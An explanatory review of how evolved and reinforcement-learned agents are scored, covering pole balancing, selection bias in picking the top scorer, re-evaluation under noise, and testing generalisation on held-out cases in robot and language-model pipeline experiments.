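# Evaluating Evolved and Learned Agents: Training Performance, Generalisation and What Was Learned

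## How agents are evolved or trained, and what their scores measure

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them. Examples include a walking robot's controller, a program that plays a board game and a language model that uses software tools. Writing the right behaviour by hand is often too hard, so engineers have a computer find it by trial and error, using either an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm tries many candidate agents, discards those that score badly and makes altered copies of those that score well. Reinforcement learning usually keeps a single agent and adjusts it gradually, based on the rewards its actions earn.

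Evolution and training both use a score to guide the search, so the final agent is more or less guaranteed to have a high score. That score is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will do elsewhere.

### Two poles on a cart

Researchers have compared evolved controllers on double-pole balancing since the 1990s. Two poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres, are hinged to a cart on a straight 4.8-metre track, and only the cart's motion keeps them up. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002), a neural network (a mathematical function built from simple connected units) receives the state of the cart and poles. Every 0.02 seconds it outputs a force between −10 and 10 newtons, which pushes the cart left or right. The attempt ends when either pole leans more than 36 degrees from vertical or the cart runs out of track. The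 task is possible because poles of different lengths respond differently to the same push, so one sequence of pushes can steady both.

In the easier version, the network's six inputs are the cart's position and velocity and each pole's angle and angular velocity. The score is the number of time steps for which both poles stay up, and a controller succeeds if it lasts 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time.

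In the harder version, the network receives the cart's position and the two angles but not the velocities. A single reading doesn't show whether a pole leaning two degrees to the left is falling or on its way back up, so the controller has to compare present readings with past ones. This requires recurrent connections, loops that give the network a memory by feeding a unit's output back in at the next step.

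### Evolving a controller

What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2018), in *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*, give a simple evolutionary algorithm for finding good weights in the version without velocities. Their network has three sensor units, ten internal units and one motor unit, which comes to 151 adjustable numbers. The procedure runs like this:

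1. Fill 20 lists with 151 random numbers each, all between −8 and 8. Each list specifies one network, and the 20 together are the population.
2. Let each network drive the cart, and record how long it keeps the poles up. This number is its fitness.
3. Copy each list and mutate the copy. Every number in it has a small chance of changing, either to a fresh random value or by a random nudge.
4. Measure the fitness of the copies too, rank parents and copies together, and keep the best 20 as the parents of the next generation. Then go back to step 3.

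In their main experiments, Pagliuca and colleagues stopped after 16 million attempts at balancing. They also added random noise to the fitness values before ranking, so that a slightly worse network occasionally survived. A training run is one complete execution, from its own random start to the final population.

Many other evolutionary algorithms combine two parents into one offspring, an operation called crossover. NEAT, introduced by Stanley and Miikkulainen, changes the wiring of the network as well as its weights. It starts from networks whose inputs connect straight to the output, and it adds units and connections by mutation. All of these algorithms share step 2, which reduces everything a controller did to one number, so how the controller earned that number does not affect selection. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents this step as a short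 function that resets the environment, runs the agent until the episode ends and returns the total reward.

### Learning from each step

Reinforcement learning uses more of what happens along the way. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities of actions) for each state, and the environment returns a reward after each action. Many methods also maintain an estimate V(s) of the total reward still to come from state s. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, a basic method updates the estimate by

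V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small step size and γ, a number no greater than one, discounts later rewards. Suppose a push takes the cart from a steady state to one in which the long pole is leaning badly. The estimate for the steady state drops at once, and the policy can shift away from that push before the episode has even ended. An evolutionary algorithm registers only that the episode was short.

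The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* calls this a wasteful use of experience and also points to the size of the search. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ ways to assign one action to each state, so a toy game with six states and four actions already has 4,096 policies. Learning what to do in each state avoids searching through whole policies. However, evolution can explore a varied collection of controllers at once, and it needs no reward until the end.

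"Reinforcement learning" can mean a type of problem or, more narrowly, a family of methods for solving it. Stanley and Miikkulainen use the first sense when they call pole balancing a reinforcement learning task, since they solve it by evolution. The term contrasts with evolution only in the narrower sense.

Training scores are hard to interpret as measures of how good the finished agent is, whether the agent was evolved or trained by reinforcement learning. Rewards collected during reinforcement learning are, if anything, harder to interpret than a fitness value, because the policy keeps changing while they accumulate. A training curve averages over a series of slightly different agents, which took some of their actions deliberately to explore.

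### The habit of splitting data

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked with what they show, has a routine way of handling this difficulty. Statlect's *training validation and test samples* describes the usual practice of dividing the labelled data at random into three parts. Practitioners fit several candidate models on the training sample, choose the one with the lowest error on the validation sample, and then measure its performance on the test sample, which has influenced neither the fitting nor the choice.

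The training sample cannot be used for the final measurement because of overfitting: a model can improve on the examples it was fitted to while staying the same or getting worse on new ones. The validation sample is also biased once it has been used to choose the best model, because that model's score is partly due to luck (selection bias).

Research on agents was slower to adopt the habit of testing on cases kept out of training. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that much work in the field still evaluated policies in exactly the environment they were trained in, with Atari video games and simulated robots as the standard examples. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) described controllers that researchers assessed in only one environment or a few.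 They noted that much of the work that tested more widely dealt with robustness, meaning performance in conditions close to those of training. One likely reason is that an agent's task comes as a simulator, not as a set of labelled examples that obviously needs dividing, and in a task like pole balancing, keeping the poles up looks like the goal itself.

The split into training, validation and test sets also works for agents, with cases in place of labelled examples. A case is one setting for trying out the agent, such as a starting state, maze, game level, opponent or task. Training cases supply the fitness or reward. Validation cases help to choose between candidates or decide when to stop, and test cases influence no choice about the agent. Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a number called a seed, partly follows this structure. Kirk and colleagues describe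 its standard protocol as training on 200 fixed levels, then measuring performance over the full distribution of levels.

### What a score is an average of

To keep different averages apart, let x be an agent and c a case. An episode is one attempt by the agent at the case, and f(x, c) is its result, such as the number of steps the poles stayed up. If the simulator and controller are both deterministic, f(x, c) is the same in every episode. With sensor noise, it varies from episode to episode.

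The expected performance of an agent is its average result over a stated distribution of cases:

J(x) = E[ f(x, c) ], with c drawn from that distribution

E is the long-run average over the draw of the case and any chance within the episode. Kirk and colleagues define the same quantity as expected return in a "contextual Markov decision process". They call a case a context. It stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the environment except the available actions, so changing the pole's length creates a new case, just as changing its starting angle does. The 2025 paper *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses the same framework. It starts from one training context and approximates how the dynamics and rewards change near it, so that the agent can also train on estimated data from nearby contexts.

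A controller's J depends on the stated range of starting states. Pagliuca and colleagues tested their controllers from states drawn at random from a range in which the cart could be up to 1.944 metres from the centre and moving at up to 1.215 metres per second, with the long pole up to 6 degrees off vertical. The same controller would have a different J over a range half as wide, and neither value would be its real performance any more than the other. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that a promise to improve "generalisation" is underspecified without further assumptions, because a change that helps in some settings can hurt in others.

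Nobody can run every case in such a range, so in practice people work with finite averages. The training score is

S(x) = [ f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ) ] / n

over n episodes on the training cases. Pagliuca and colleagues used n = 8, with each result expressed as a fraction of 1,000 steps. A controller that lasted the full 1,000 steps from six starts, 400 from another and 200 from the last would score (6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 8 = 0.825.

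Let J_train(x) be the expected performance of x on the training cases and J_new(x) its expected performance on new ones. The generalisation gap is J_train(x) − J_new(x). A poor controller can have a small gap. For example, one that pushes at random drops the poles quickly wherever it starts, so its gap is close to zero. The gap is also misleading if the new cases are easier or harder than the old ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on the test cases as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, for instance when a user cares more about a predictable result than a high one.

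### From a score to an ability

Three gaps separate a high training score from the claim that an agent has some ability. Two of them are differences between numbers, and these add up:

S(x) − J_new(x) = [ S(x) − J_train(x) ] + [ J_train(x) − J_new(x) ]

**The measured training score may differ from the true average on the training cases.** Suppose small random jolts disturb the cart, and from a certain start a controller lasts 1,000 steps in 60% of episodes and falls at step 100 in the rest. Its true average from that start is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 640 steps, but a single episode records either 1,000 or 100. Re-evaluation (measuring the chosen agent again on fresh episodes) brings the estimate closer to 640 and requires no new kinds of case.

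**The average on the training cases may differ from the average on new ones.** In one of Pagliuca and colleagues' conditions, the eight training starts were always the same, and each had a single disturbance: an off-centre cart, a moving cart or one leaning pole. A controller could master all eight and still fail when the cart starts near the end of the track, rolling outwards, with both poles leaning. If half of all new starts were like that, and the controller lasted 100 steps on those and the full 1,000 on the rest, J_new would be 0.55, compared with a J_train of 1. Detecting this gap requires starts other than the original eight, such as the grid of 625 that became a common test for this task.

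How the training cases are chosen determines which of these two differences explains a disappointing result. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran a condition in which every training episode began from a random state within the full range. J_train is then already an average over the whole range, so a test on the same range has no generalisation gap. The remaining difference is measurement error, because eight random starts are a small sample of that range. In this condition, the experimenters re-evaluated the parents in every generation.

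The same distinction clarifies an example from Risi and colleagues, in which a simulated two-legged walker meets new random terrain in each episode. The walker counts as successful if it averages more than 300 points over 100 consecutive terrains. A weak walker can do well once on an easy terrain, so they set each walker's fitness to its average score over 16 episodes. They describe this as narrowing the gap between the training and test sets. In terms of J, though, training and testing draw terrains from the same distribution, and the extra 15 episodes make the training score a better estimate of the same average over that distribution.

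A good average on new cases may not show the ability that people infer from it. Testing on more cases does not close this gap, because it lies between the score and its interpretation rather than between two scores. In the harder pole-balancing task, designers withheld the velocities so that a controller would have to estimate them to succeed. But a controller might instead keep the poles up by jerking the cart rapidly back and forth. It would then achieve a high average on new starts without estimating velocities.

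## Why the best score in a population overstates the agent

A score from a handful of episodes depends partly on luck. For a controller picked at random, good and bad luck cancel out on average, so its training score S(x) is a fair estimate of its true average J_train(x). The top scorer in a population is picked for its high score, which may come from ability, luck or, most often, both, so that score tends to be too high even when every episode ran correctly. This is called selection bias, the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, credits the last term to Smith and Winkler (2006).

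### Two hundred equal controllers

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has produced 200 controllers, each of which has a 60% chance of success in each episode. The experimenters, who don't know this, test each one on 10 episodes and pick the one with the most successes.

A single controller succeeds ten times out of ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. With 200 controllers trying, the probability that at least one manages it is

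1 − (1 − 0.6¹⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If no controller succeeds in all ten episodes, the best record is almost certainly nine out of ten, since the chance that none reaches nine is below 1 in 10,000. Across both cases, the winning score averages 0.97. If the experimenters then run the winner for 1,000 fresh episodes, it will succeed in about 600 of them. Its score drops because it won through luck in its first ten episodes, not because the controller got worse.

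A smaller population would have misled the experimenters less. Among 20 such controllers, a perfect record turns up only 11% of the time.

### How large the bias is

The bias remains when the candidates' true averages differ. Let b be the candidate with the highest true average, J_train(b). The top score in the population can't be lower than b's score, which averages J_train(b). So the top score averages at least J_train(b), and the winner's true average can't be higher than that. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality and links it to overfitting in machine learning.

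When all n candidates share the same true average m, a simple formula gives the approximate size:

average top score ≈ m + s × k(n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in one candidate's score, and k(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula requires the noise to be independent and roughly normal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives k(4) ≈ 1.03 and k(16) ≈ 1.77. For 200 candidates, k is about 2.75, so increasing the population from 16 to 200 raises the bias by only about half.

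The noise in a success rate p measured over r episodes is s = √(p(1 − p)/r). For ten episodes at p = 0.6, the noise is 0.155 and the estimated average top score is 0.6 + 0.155 × 2.75 ≈ 1.03. No success rate can exceed 1, so the normal approximation is too crude for ten episodes, and the exact figure of 0.97 is the one to use. The approximation is much better with 100 episodes per controller, where the noise falls to 0.049 and the average top score to about 0.73. With 1,000 episodes, the average top score is 0.64. Because the noise shrinks with the square root of r, halving the bias takes four times as many episodes.

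### When some candidates really are better

In a real population some controllers are better than others, and a high score is some evidence of which ones. Let the true averages have mean m and standard deviation t. The scores then have variance t² + s², of which t² comes from real differences and s² from noise. If both are normally distributed, the best guess of a candidate's true average, given its score S, is

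m + [ t² / (t² + s²) ] × (S − m)

The fraction in brackets pulls the score back towards the population mean, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. With 200 equal controllers, t is zero, so the fraction is zero and the best guess is 0.6 whatever the score.

Suppose instead that the true success rates vary around 0.6 with t = 0.1. After ten episodes, s² is 0.024 and the fraction is 0.01/0.034, or about 0.29, so the estimated true rate of a controller with a perfect record is roughly 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.4 = 0.72. After 100 episodes, the fraction is 0.81. The top score among 200 controllers then averages 0.91, and the winner's true rate averages 0.85. The winner is nearly as good as the best controller in the population, which has a true rate of about 0.87, but its score still overstates its true rate by six percentage points on average.

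The winner needs no extra correction for having won if the assumptions about the population hold. The formula requires values for m, t and s. The noise s can be estimated from the episode results, and subtracting s² from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of t². *SAGE* (2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to a search over prompts for a language model, where the chained gain was 29.4% before correction. The correction is large because the noise exceeded the spread of true effects.

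Hu and Tang measured this bias in experiments where a language model repeatedly writes four new versions of its own instructions. Each loop scores the versions on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions. They also scored candidates on 600 questions that were not used for selection. When they picked winners on 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average of its generation was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In their pre-registered runs, the final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Some of this gap comes from reusing the same questions for many generations, rather than from choosing the best of four once.

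Requiring a candidate to beat the current one can increase the bias. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. A keep-if-better rule accepts it about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the system's performance by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

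### Lucky survivors

Many evolutionary algorithms copy their best candidates unchanged into the next generation, a practice known as elitism. This prevents the search from losing a good solution to a harmful mutation. But if the algorithm also keeps the old scores, a candidate that scored well by luck can survive for many generations.

Suppose a controller with a true success rate of 60% has scored ten out of ten. A better controller, with a true rate of 80%, must also score ten out of ten to tie with it, and the probability of that is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If both controllers ran ten fresh episodes, the better one would score higher about 78% of the time and tie another 12%.

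Stored scores also distort the usual graph of progress, which plots the best score so far against the number of generations. That line can never fall. If every generation consisted of 200 new controllers with a true rate of 60%, the chance of having seen a perfect score would rise from 70% after one generation to 97% after three. The graph would show improvement even though the controllers had not improved.

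In *Half a billion simulations*, Schmitt, Rey-Coyrehourcq and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary algorithm to set five unknown parameters in a model of Neolithic settlements. They ran 100 simulations for every candidate setting, but with millions of candidates they still expected some to score well by luck and stay in the population. They therefore used one evaluation in every hundred to re-test an old setting. At the end they ran 10,000 more simulations for each of the 200 surviving settings. Only 62 remained on the Pareto front, the set of compromises that no other setting beats on all the goals at once. A very small correction can push a setting off the front, so the loss of 138 settings doesn't show how large the overestimates were.

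Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test for replacing the best agent. Their algorithm re-evaluates its champion in every generation and averages all the results. A new candidate that beats this average once becomes a challenger. One lucky episode is not enough to replace the champion, because the challenger must run at least as many episodes as the champion has and achieve a higher average.

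A champion with a lucky score may also hold back the search, because later candidates have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found that the measured gains from changes accepted later in a run were overstated less than the noise alone would predict. This is consistent with lock-in, but their experiments didn't isolate the cause.

### Noise in the measurement and luck in the cases

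The luck discussed so far comes from the same controller getting different results in the same situation. A controller can also be lucky in the situations it draws. *Robust optimization through neuroevolution* (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes the two. With a noisy measurement, each candidate has one true fitness and the readings scatter around it, usually symmetrically. When the situations vary, a candidate's true fitness itself changes from one situation to the next, and how it changes depends on the candidate.

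This matters for deciding what to repeat. Suppose a controller runs r episodes on each of k randomly drawn cases. As an estimate of its average over the whole range of cases, its score has variance

B/k + W/(kr)

where B is the variance of its true results between cases and W is the average variance between episodes on the same case. Running the same eight starting states a hundred times each shrinks the W term and does nothing to B. Only more cases will do that.

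A worse controller can also rank first because it was tested on easier cases. Suppose controller A balances its poles for 900 steps from an easy start and 300 from a hard one, while controller B manages 800 and 200. A is better by 100 steps from either start, but if A is tested from the hard start and B from the easy one, B scores 500 steps more. Testing both from the same start would rank them correctly.

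Pagliuca and Nolfi built their method around this point:

1. At the start of a generation, draw a table of random cases. Every candidate in that generation faces the same ones, and its fitness is its average over them.
2. Draw a new table every generation, or every few generations. Sharing cases removes differences in difficulty, but it can't stop a candidate from winning because these particular cases happen to suit it. Such a candidate tends to drop out once the cases change.
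3. Re-evaluate candidates that survive from earlier generations, so that nobody keeps a place on the strength of an old score.
4. Take the best candidate of each generation and test it on a separate, larger set of cases that stays fixed for the whole run. The agent that does best there is the result of the run.

The last step covers every generation because the final population may not contain the best agent. In a noticeable share of the runs, the best agent appeared in the middle or even near the beginning.

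They tested the method on a harder form of double-pole balancing, in which the second pole is half as long as the first rather than a tenth as long. Each run had a budget of 32 million episodes, with 20 episodes per candidate and 500 in the separate test. The table gives the average result over 40 runs, as a fraction of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

| Algorithm | Cases never change | New cases every 10 generations | New cases every generation |
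|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and mutated copies | 0.043 | 0.335 | 0.151 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.552 | 0.567 |

The first row shows the simple algorithm that ranks parents and copies together. When trained on fixed cases, it overfitted severely, producing controllers that dropped the poles almost at once from new starting states. The last three algorithms keep a probability distribution over network weights and shift it towards whatever scored well, so they carry information from one set of cases to the next. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that this helps the algorithms average over changing conditions. It would also explain why sNES and xNES could cope with new cases every generation, while the simple algorithm did better when the cases changed more slowly.

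They also varied the number of episodes per candidate while holding the total budget fixed, so more episodes meant fewer generations. With xNES, the result rose from 0.087 with one episode to 0.607 with 100, then fell to 0.517 with 1,000. For most of the algorithms, about 50 episodes came close to the best result.

These figures still have a small bias, because the 500 validation episodes used to choose the agent also supply its published score. The bias is small because the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.022, and because the agents from one run are closely related and face the same episodes. Luck therefore raises or lowers their scores largely together and has little effect on which agent is chosen. An unbiased figure would still need a third set of episodes.

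### Evolving pipelines of language models

The same problem occurs when the candidates are systems built from language models. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved pipelines in which one small model writes a Python program, the computer runs it against tests, and another model tries to repair it using the error message. The search could change which model did which job, the prompts, the number of repair rounds and a few other settings. It kept a population of 20 and copied the top two into each new generation.

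A full test on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming exercises, took about 15 minutes per pipeline, so the search used only 25 problems at a time. Every pipeline in a generation got the same 25, and the next generation got a different sample. McAndrews then ran the winner of each search five times on all 164 problems. One winner had scored 22 out of 25 (88%) in its search and averaged 93.8 out of 164 (57%) on the full set. Another had scored 21 out of 25 (84%) and averaged 98.2 (60%).

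The scores fell from 88% to 57% and from 84% to 60%. The 164 problems include the ones that the search had sampled from, so the drop is mainly a gap between a measured score and a true average, not the effect of a new kind of problem. Selection can account for a good part of it. If 20 pipelines all had a true success rate of 57% and their results varied independently, the best would score about 19 out of 25 (76%) in a single generation. The best score over a whole search would be higher still, particularly if one generation drew an easy sample.

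The reversal in rank is weaker evidence than it appears. The search that reached 22 sampled without regard to difficulty, while the other balanced easy and hard problems, so the two search scores aren't quite comparable. A difference of one problem in 25 is also far too small to rank two pipelines. The comparison does illustrate how little information the search scores gave about which winner was better.

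McAndrews also reports that scores from a single run on all 164 problems fell by 5 to 7% when averaged over five runs, and attributes this to evolution choosing lucky pipelines. The evolved champion fell from 106 to 98.2, but a single language model with no pipeline, which no search had selected, fell by almost the same proportion, from 82 to 76.6. Two hand-designed pipelines also fell, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selection by the evolutionary algorithm. Ordinary luck is also a poor explanation, because an unselected first run should score below its later average about as often as above it, and all four scored well above. Good first runs may have been more likely to end up in the table, or something about the setup may have changed between the single runs and the repeats.

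McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per pipeline during the search, or turning off the randomness in the models' answers. The evidence is mixed on whether either change would help the search find better pipelines.

### Does re-evaluation help the search?

*Limited Evaluation Evolutionary Optimization of Large Neural Networks* (2018) describes how noise can cause a good network to get a low score and die out, or a bad one to get a high score and survive. Its experiments evolved networks using small batches of training data, and larger batches were associated with better accuracy on validation data.

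Theorists have nonetheless found problems on which re-evaluation does serious harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) studies an algorithm that keeps a single parent, a string of n zeros and ones. At each step it makes one mutated copy, which replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3. With probability q, noise flips one random bit before scoring.

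Earlier work showed that if the algorithm re-evaluates the parent at every comparison, its running time is polynomial in n only at noise rates up to about log(n)/n², which is tiny for long strings. Antipov and Doerr proved that if the algorithm keeps the parent's first score instead, and each mutation flips one bit, it needs at most about (1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² steps on average. At q = 0.2, that is less than twice the corresponding bound without noise.

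A string of 100 bits that starts with 90 ones shows why. Suppose noise flips the zero at position 91 during scoring, so that the string's recorded score is higher than its true score. The algorithm will then reject copies that score lower than this. But a single mutation would produce a string whose true score is that high, and sooner or later the algorithm will make that mutation. Re-evaluating the parent risks a worse error, because each time noise may flip one of the 90 leading ones. If it flips the one at position 31, the parent scores 30, and a copy with only 40 leading ones can replace it. Because the algorithm re-evaluates at every step, such errors keep happening, and each can undo a great deal of progress.

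Their experiments showed the same contrast. With 512-bit strings and an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, the version that ignored the noise found the best string in all 128 runs. The version with re-evaluation got less than a tenth of the way to it on average.

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, had already found something similar for an even easier task, maximising the number of ones in a string. They also proved that noise can speed up evolution on a deceptive problem, where the score leads away from the best solution and misreading it can therefore help.

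These proofs cover only re-evaluation in which a single new reading replaces the old one. Stork and colleagues' algorithm averages all of the champion's readings, so the earlier ones still count after a bad episode. Pole balancing also differs from a bit-string problem because a lucky controller may not be one small mutation away from a controller whose true performance matches the lucky score. Antipov and Doerr are optimistic that their result extends to other problems, but they haven't proved it.

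Simulated robots provide a test closer to practice. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) evolved controllers for five robots, evaluating each candidate over 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 episodes. Each episode began from a slightly different posture. They increased the total budget in proportion to the number of episodes, so using more episodes did not reduce the number of generations. More episodes improved final performance for the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, made no significant difference for the Halfcheetah, and worsened performance for the Walker.

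Carvalho and Nolfi also measured how noisy the selection was, by evaluating each population twice and checking how far candidates moved in the ranking. On a scale where 0% means the two rankings agree no better than chance, agreement ranged from 25% for the Hopper to 3% for the Humanoid. Evolution still produced effective walking in every robot but the Humanoid, which also learned to walk in most runs once the starting postures varied less.

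They offer two explanations for the Walker. First, noise sometimes lets mediocre candidates survive, which can help a search escape a dead end. Second, averaging over many episodes may favour safe strategies with modest results over ones that sometimes do very well and sometimes fail. But they also judged the final robots by their average, so a safe strategy with a higher average should count as better. The second explanation therefore works only if the risky strategies are better starting points for later improvement.

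### Choosing an agent and reporting its score

The results on both sides concern how good an agent the search finds. They don't show that the agent's score in the search is accurate. Carvalho and Nolfi measured their final robots on ten fresh episodes, including the robots from searches that used a single episode per candidate. Antipov and Doerr counted a run as finished only when the algorithm had found the best string and also scored it correctly. They could check this because they knew the true scores, which a robot designer doesn't.

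*Valuing Winners* draws the same distinction, for experiments in general, between picking the best option and estimating how good that option is. The right correction depends on which goal matters. For example, if every candidate has the same number of episodes and the same noise, shrinkage, which pulls all the scores towards the mean, improves the estimate of the winner's performance but leaves the ranking unchanged.

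Hu and Tang tried to improve both the final result and the accuracy of the reported gain within one system. They replaced the simple keep-if-better rule with stricter ones, including a rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None of the stricter rules improved the final result over whole runs, and the confirmation rule finished 1.6 points lower on average, a difference within the noise. To make the reported gain more accurate, they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop's own scoring of candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

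How much to re-evaluate during the search therefore depends on the algorithm, the task and the budget. Regardless, the chosen agent needs fresh episodes for its reported score. In the example with 200 controllers, one generation used 2,000 episodes. Running the winner on another 200 would estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Those 200 episodes have to be run after the controller is chosen. Giving each of the ten leading controllers 200 fresh episodes and keeping the best is a better way to choose, but the winning score will again tend to be too high because it was selected as the highest of ten. If all ten still have a true rate of 60%, the best of the new scores will average about 65%, so the winner needs another set of episodes before its score is reported.

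## Perfect training scores and failure in new situations

Testing an agent on fresh episodes corrects a score inflated by luck, but if those episodes repeat the training cases, they can't show what the agent will do in other situations. Pinville and colleagues evolved neural controllers for a simulated robot that had to find its way through the same maze from the same starting position every time. Their simulator had no friction or wheel slip, and they describe no random noise, so a single trial should have measured a controller's performance exactly. The search reached the highest possible score after about 71,000 trials, roughly 2% of the trials it was allowed. The researchers then tested the best controller from each of 20 training runs on 180 variations of the maze and starting position, and the median controller succeeded in three of them.

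S(x) and J_train(x), as defined earlier, were equal and perfect, so the whole shortfall was a generalisation gap. The controllers had overfitted to a single maze. A controller that works in three mazes and one that works in 170 can both score perfectly on the training maze, so we can't use that score to tell them apart.

### Robustness and generalisation

Robustness is an agent's ability to cope with small changes to its training conditions, such as a little sensor noise or a start a few centimetres to the left. Pinville and colleagues treat it as a special case of generalisation, which also covers situations very different from training, such as an arena twice the size or a completely different starting position. No particular amount of change separates the two, but an agent can handle small disturbances very well and still fail in a new maze.

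Their formal definition uses training, validation and test cases. F(x, ω) is the fitness of controller x on case ω, and G(x, Ω) is the sum of its fitness over a set of cases Ω. The evaluation set Ω_eval contains the training and validation cases together, because both influence which controllers survive. A controller x is "optimally general" if it meets two conditions:

- G(y, Ω_eval) ≤ G(x, Ω_eval) for every possible controller y
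- G(x, Ω_eval) / |Ω_eval| ≈ G(x, Ω_test) / |Ω_test|

Here |Ω| is the number of cases in a set, so the second condition compares averages. A controller that had memorised every evaluation case could meet the first condition and fail the second, while one that never moves could do the opposite. The definition describes an ideal, since nobody can compare a controller with every other possible one. It also sets no threshold for how close the two averages have to be, which matters when judging results.

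### Five ways to spend 3.8 million trials

At the base of a T-shaped maze, the robot receives two letters, first A or B and then, after a pause, X or Y. Its motors stay off until both letters have gone, so it needs some kind of memory. It should turn left at the junction after A then X, and right after any other pair. Each trial covers all four pairs. A correct turn earns three points for A-X and one point for each other pair, so a controller that ignores the letters and always turns the same way scores three out of six.

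Pinville and colleagues compared five methods, giving each 200 controllers per generation and about 3.8 million trials in total. A method that tests each controller on more cases therefore runs for fewer generations. The last column shows the number of runs, out of 20, that produced a controller that solved at least 150 of the 180 validation cases.

| Cases used to score each controller | Generations | Successful runs |
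|---|---|---|
| One fixed case | 19,000 | 0 |
| Ten random cases, fixed for the whole run | 1,900 | 6 |
| Ten random cases, redrawn every generation | 1,900 | 12 |
| All 180 validation cases | 110 | 1 |
| One fixed case, plus an estimate for the other 180 (ProGAb) | 10,000 | 14 |

(They give the threshold as 150 in one place and 170 in another, but 150 fits their medians better.)

At the end of the runs, the median controller solved 3 validation cases when evolved on one fixed case, 80 with ten fixed cases, 153 with redrawn cases and 170 with ProGAb, the paper's own method. Scoring every controller on all 180 cases did clearly worse than either method that used ten, presumably because 110 generations is too few to evolve much. No method did significantly better after 3.8 million trials than after 1.9 million.

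The figure of 153 may overstate how well those controllers generalise, because they had trained on the validation cases. With ten of the 180 drawn in each of 1,900 generations, each case was used about 105 times on average. ProGAb also used the validation cases during its search. The fair measurement comes from a separate set of 180 test cases, of which the median ProGAb controller solved 150. Starting positions in the test cases varied by up to 20 units in each direction, compared with 40 for validation, and the maze sizes and starting angles covered the same ranges. The T-maze result therefore shows success on new cases within the range of the validation cases.

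### How ProGAb works

The name stands for promoting the generalisation ability. The method tries to tell perfect scorers apart without running all of them on 180 cases. In each generation it does the following:

1. Run every controller on the single training case. Record its fitness and its behaviour, which is a long string of zeros and ones giving the state of every sensor and motor at every step.
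2. Estimate how each controller would do on the validation cases. The estimate is a weighted average of the results of controllers that have already run on those cases, with more weight on those that behaved similarly.
3. Give each controller a diversity score, equal to the difference between its behaviour and that of the most similar controller already tested on the validation cases.
4. Pick one controller that does well on the training case and behaves unlike those already tested. Run it on all the validation cases, and add its exact result to the record.
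5. Select parents that do well on some combination of training fitness, estimated validation score and diversity. Mutate them and start again.

The estimate in step 2 is

Ĝ(c) = Σ G(cᵢ) d(cᵢ, c)⁻² / Σ d(cᵢ, c)⁻²

where the sums run over the tested controllers cᵢ, and d counts the positions at which two behaviour strings differ. Suppose the record holds two controllers, one that solved 160 cases and one that solved 40. A new controller differs from the first in 10 positions and from the second in 20. The first gets four times the weight, so the estimate is (4 × 160 + 40) / 5 = 136.

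Each generation, this requires 200 trials on the training case and 180 for the one full validation test, whereas testing every controller on every validation case would require 36,000. The reduction depends on the assumption that controllers which act alike in one maze will do about equally well in others. That can't always be true, since two controllers may act identically until they meet a situation that the training maze doesn't contain.

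Among successful runs, ProGAb reached the threshold after a median of about 0.4 million trials, and the redrawing method after 1.2 million. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate, because the methods also measured diversity differently. All five rewarded it, but ProGAb compared controllers with those it had already tested, while the other four compared them with the rest of the population.

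### A harder test with a larger arena

In a second task, the robot explores an arena, picks up balls one at a time and carries them to a basket. It has 3,000 time steps to deliver four balls. The task was hard, and only 13 of 20 evolutionary runs on a single case found a controller that delivered all four.

All 30 validation cases used the same arena size and starting angle, with two starting positions and 15 arrangements of the balls. The 600 test cases used a slightly larger arena, ten starting positions and four starting angles. Controllers evolved on redrawn cases delivered a median of 2.13 balls on the validation cases and 0.74 on the test cases. ProGAb's median fell from 2.63 to 2.23.

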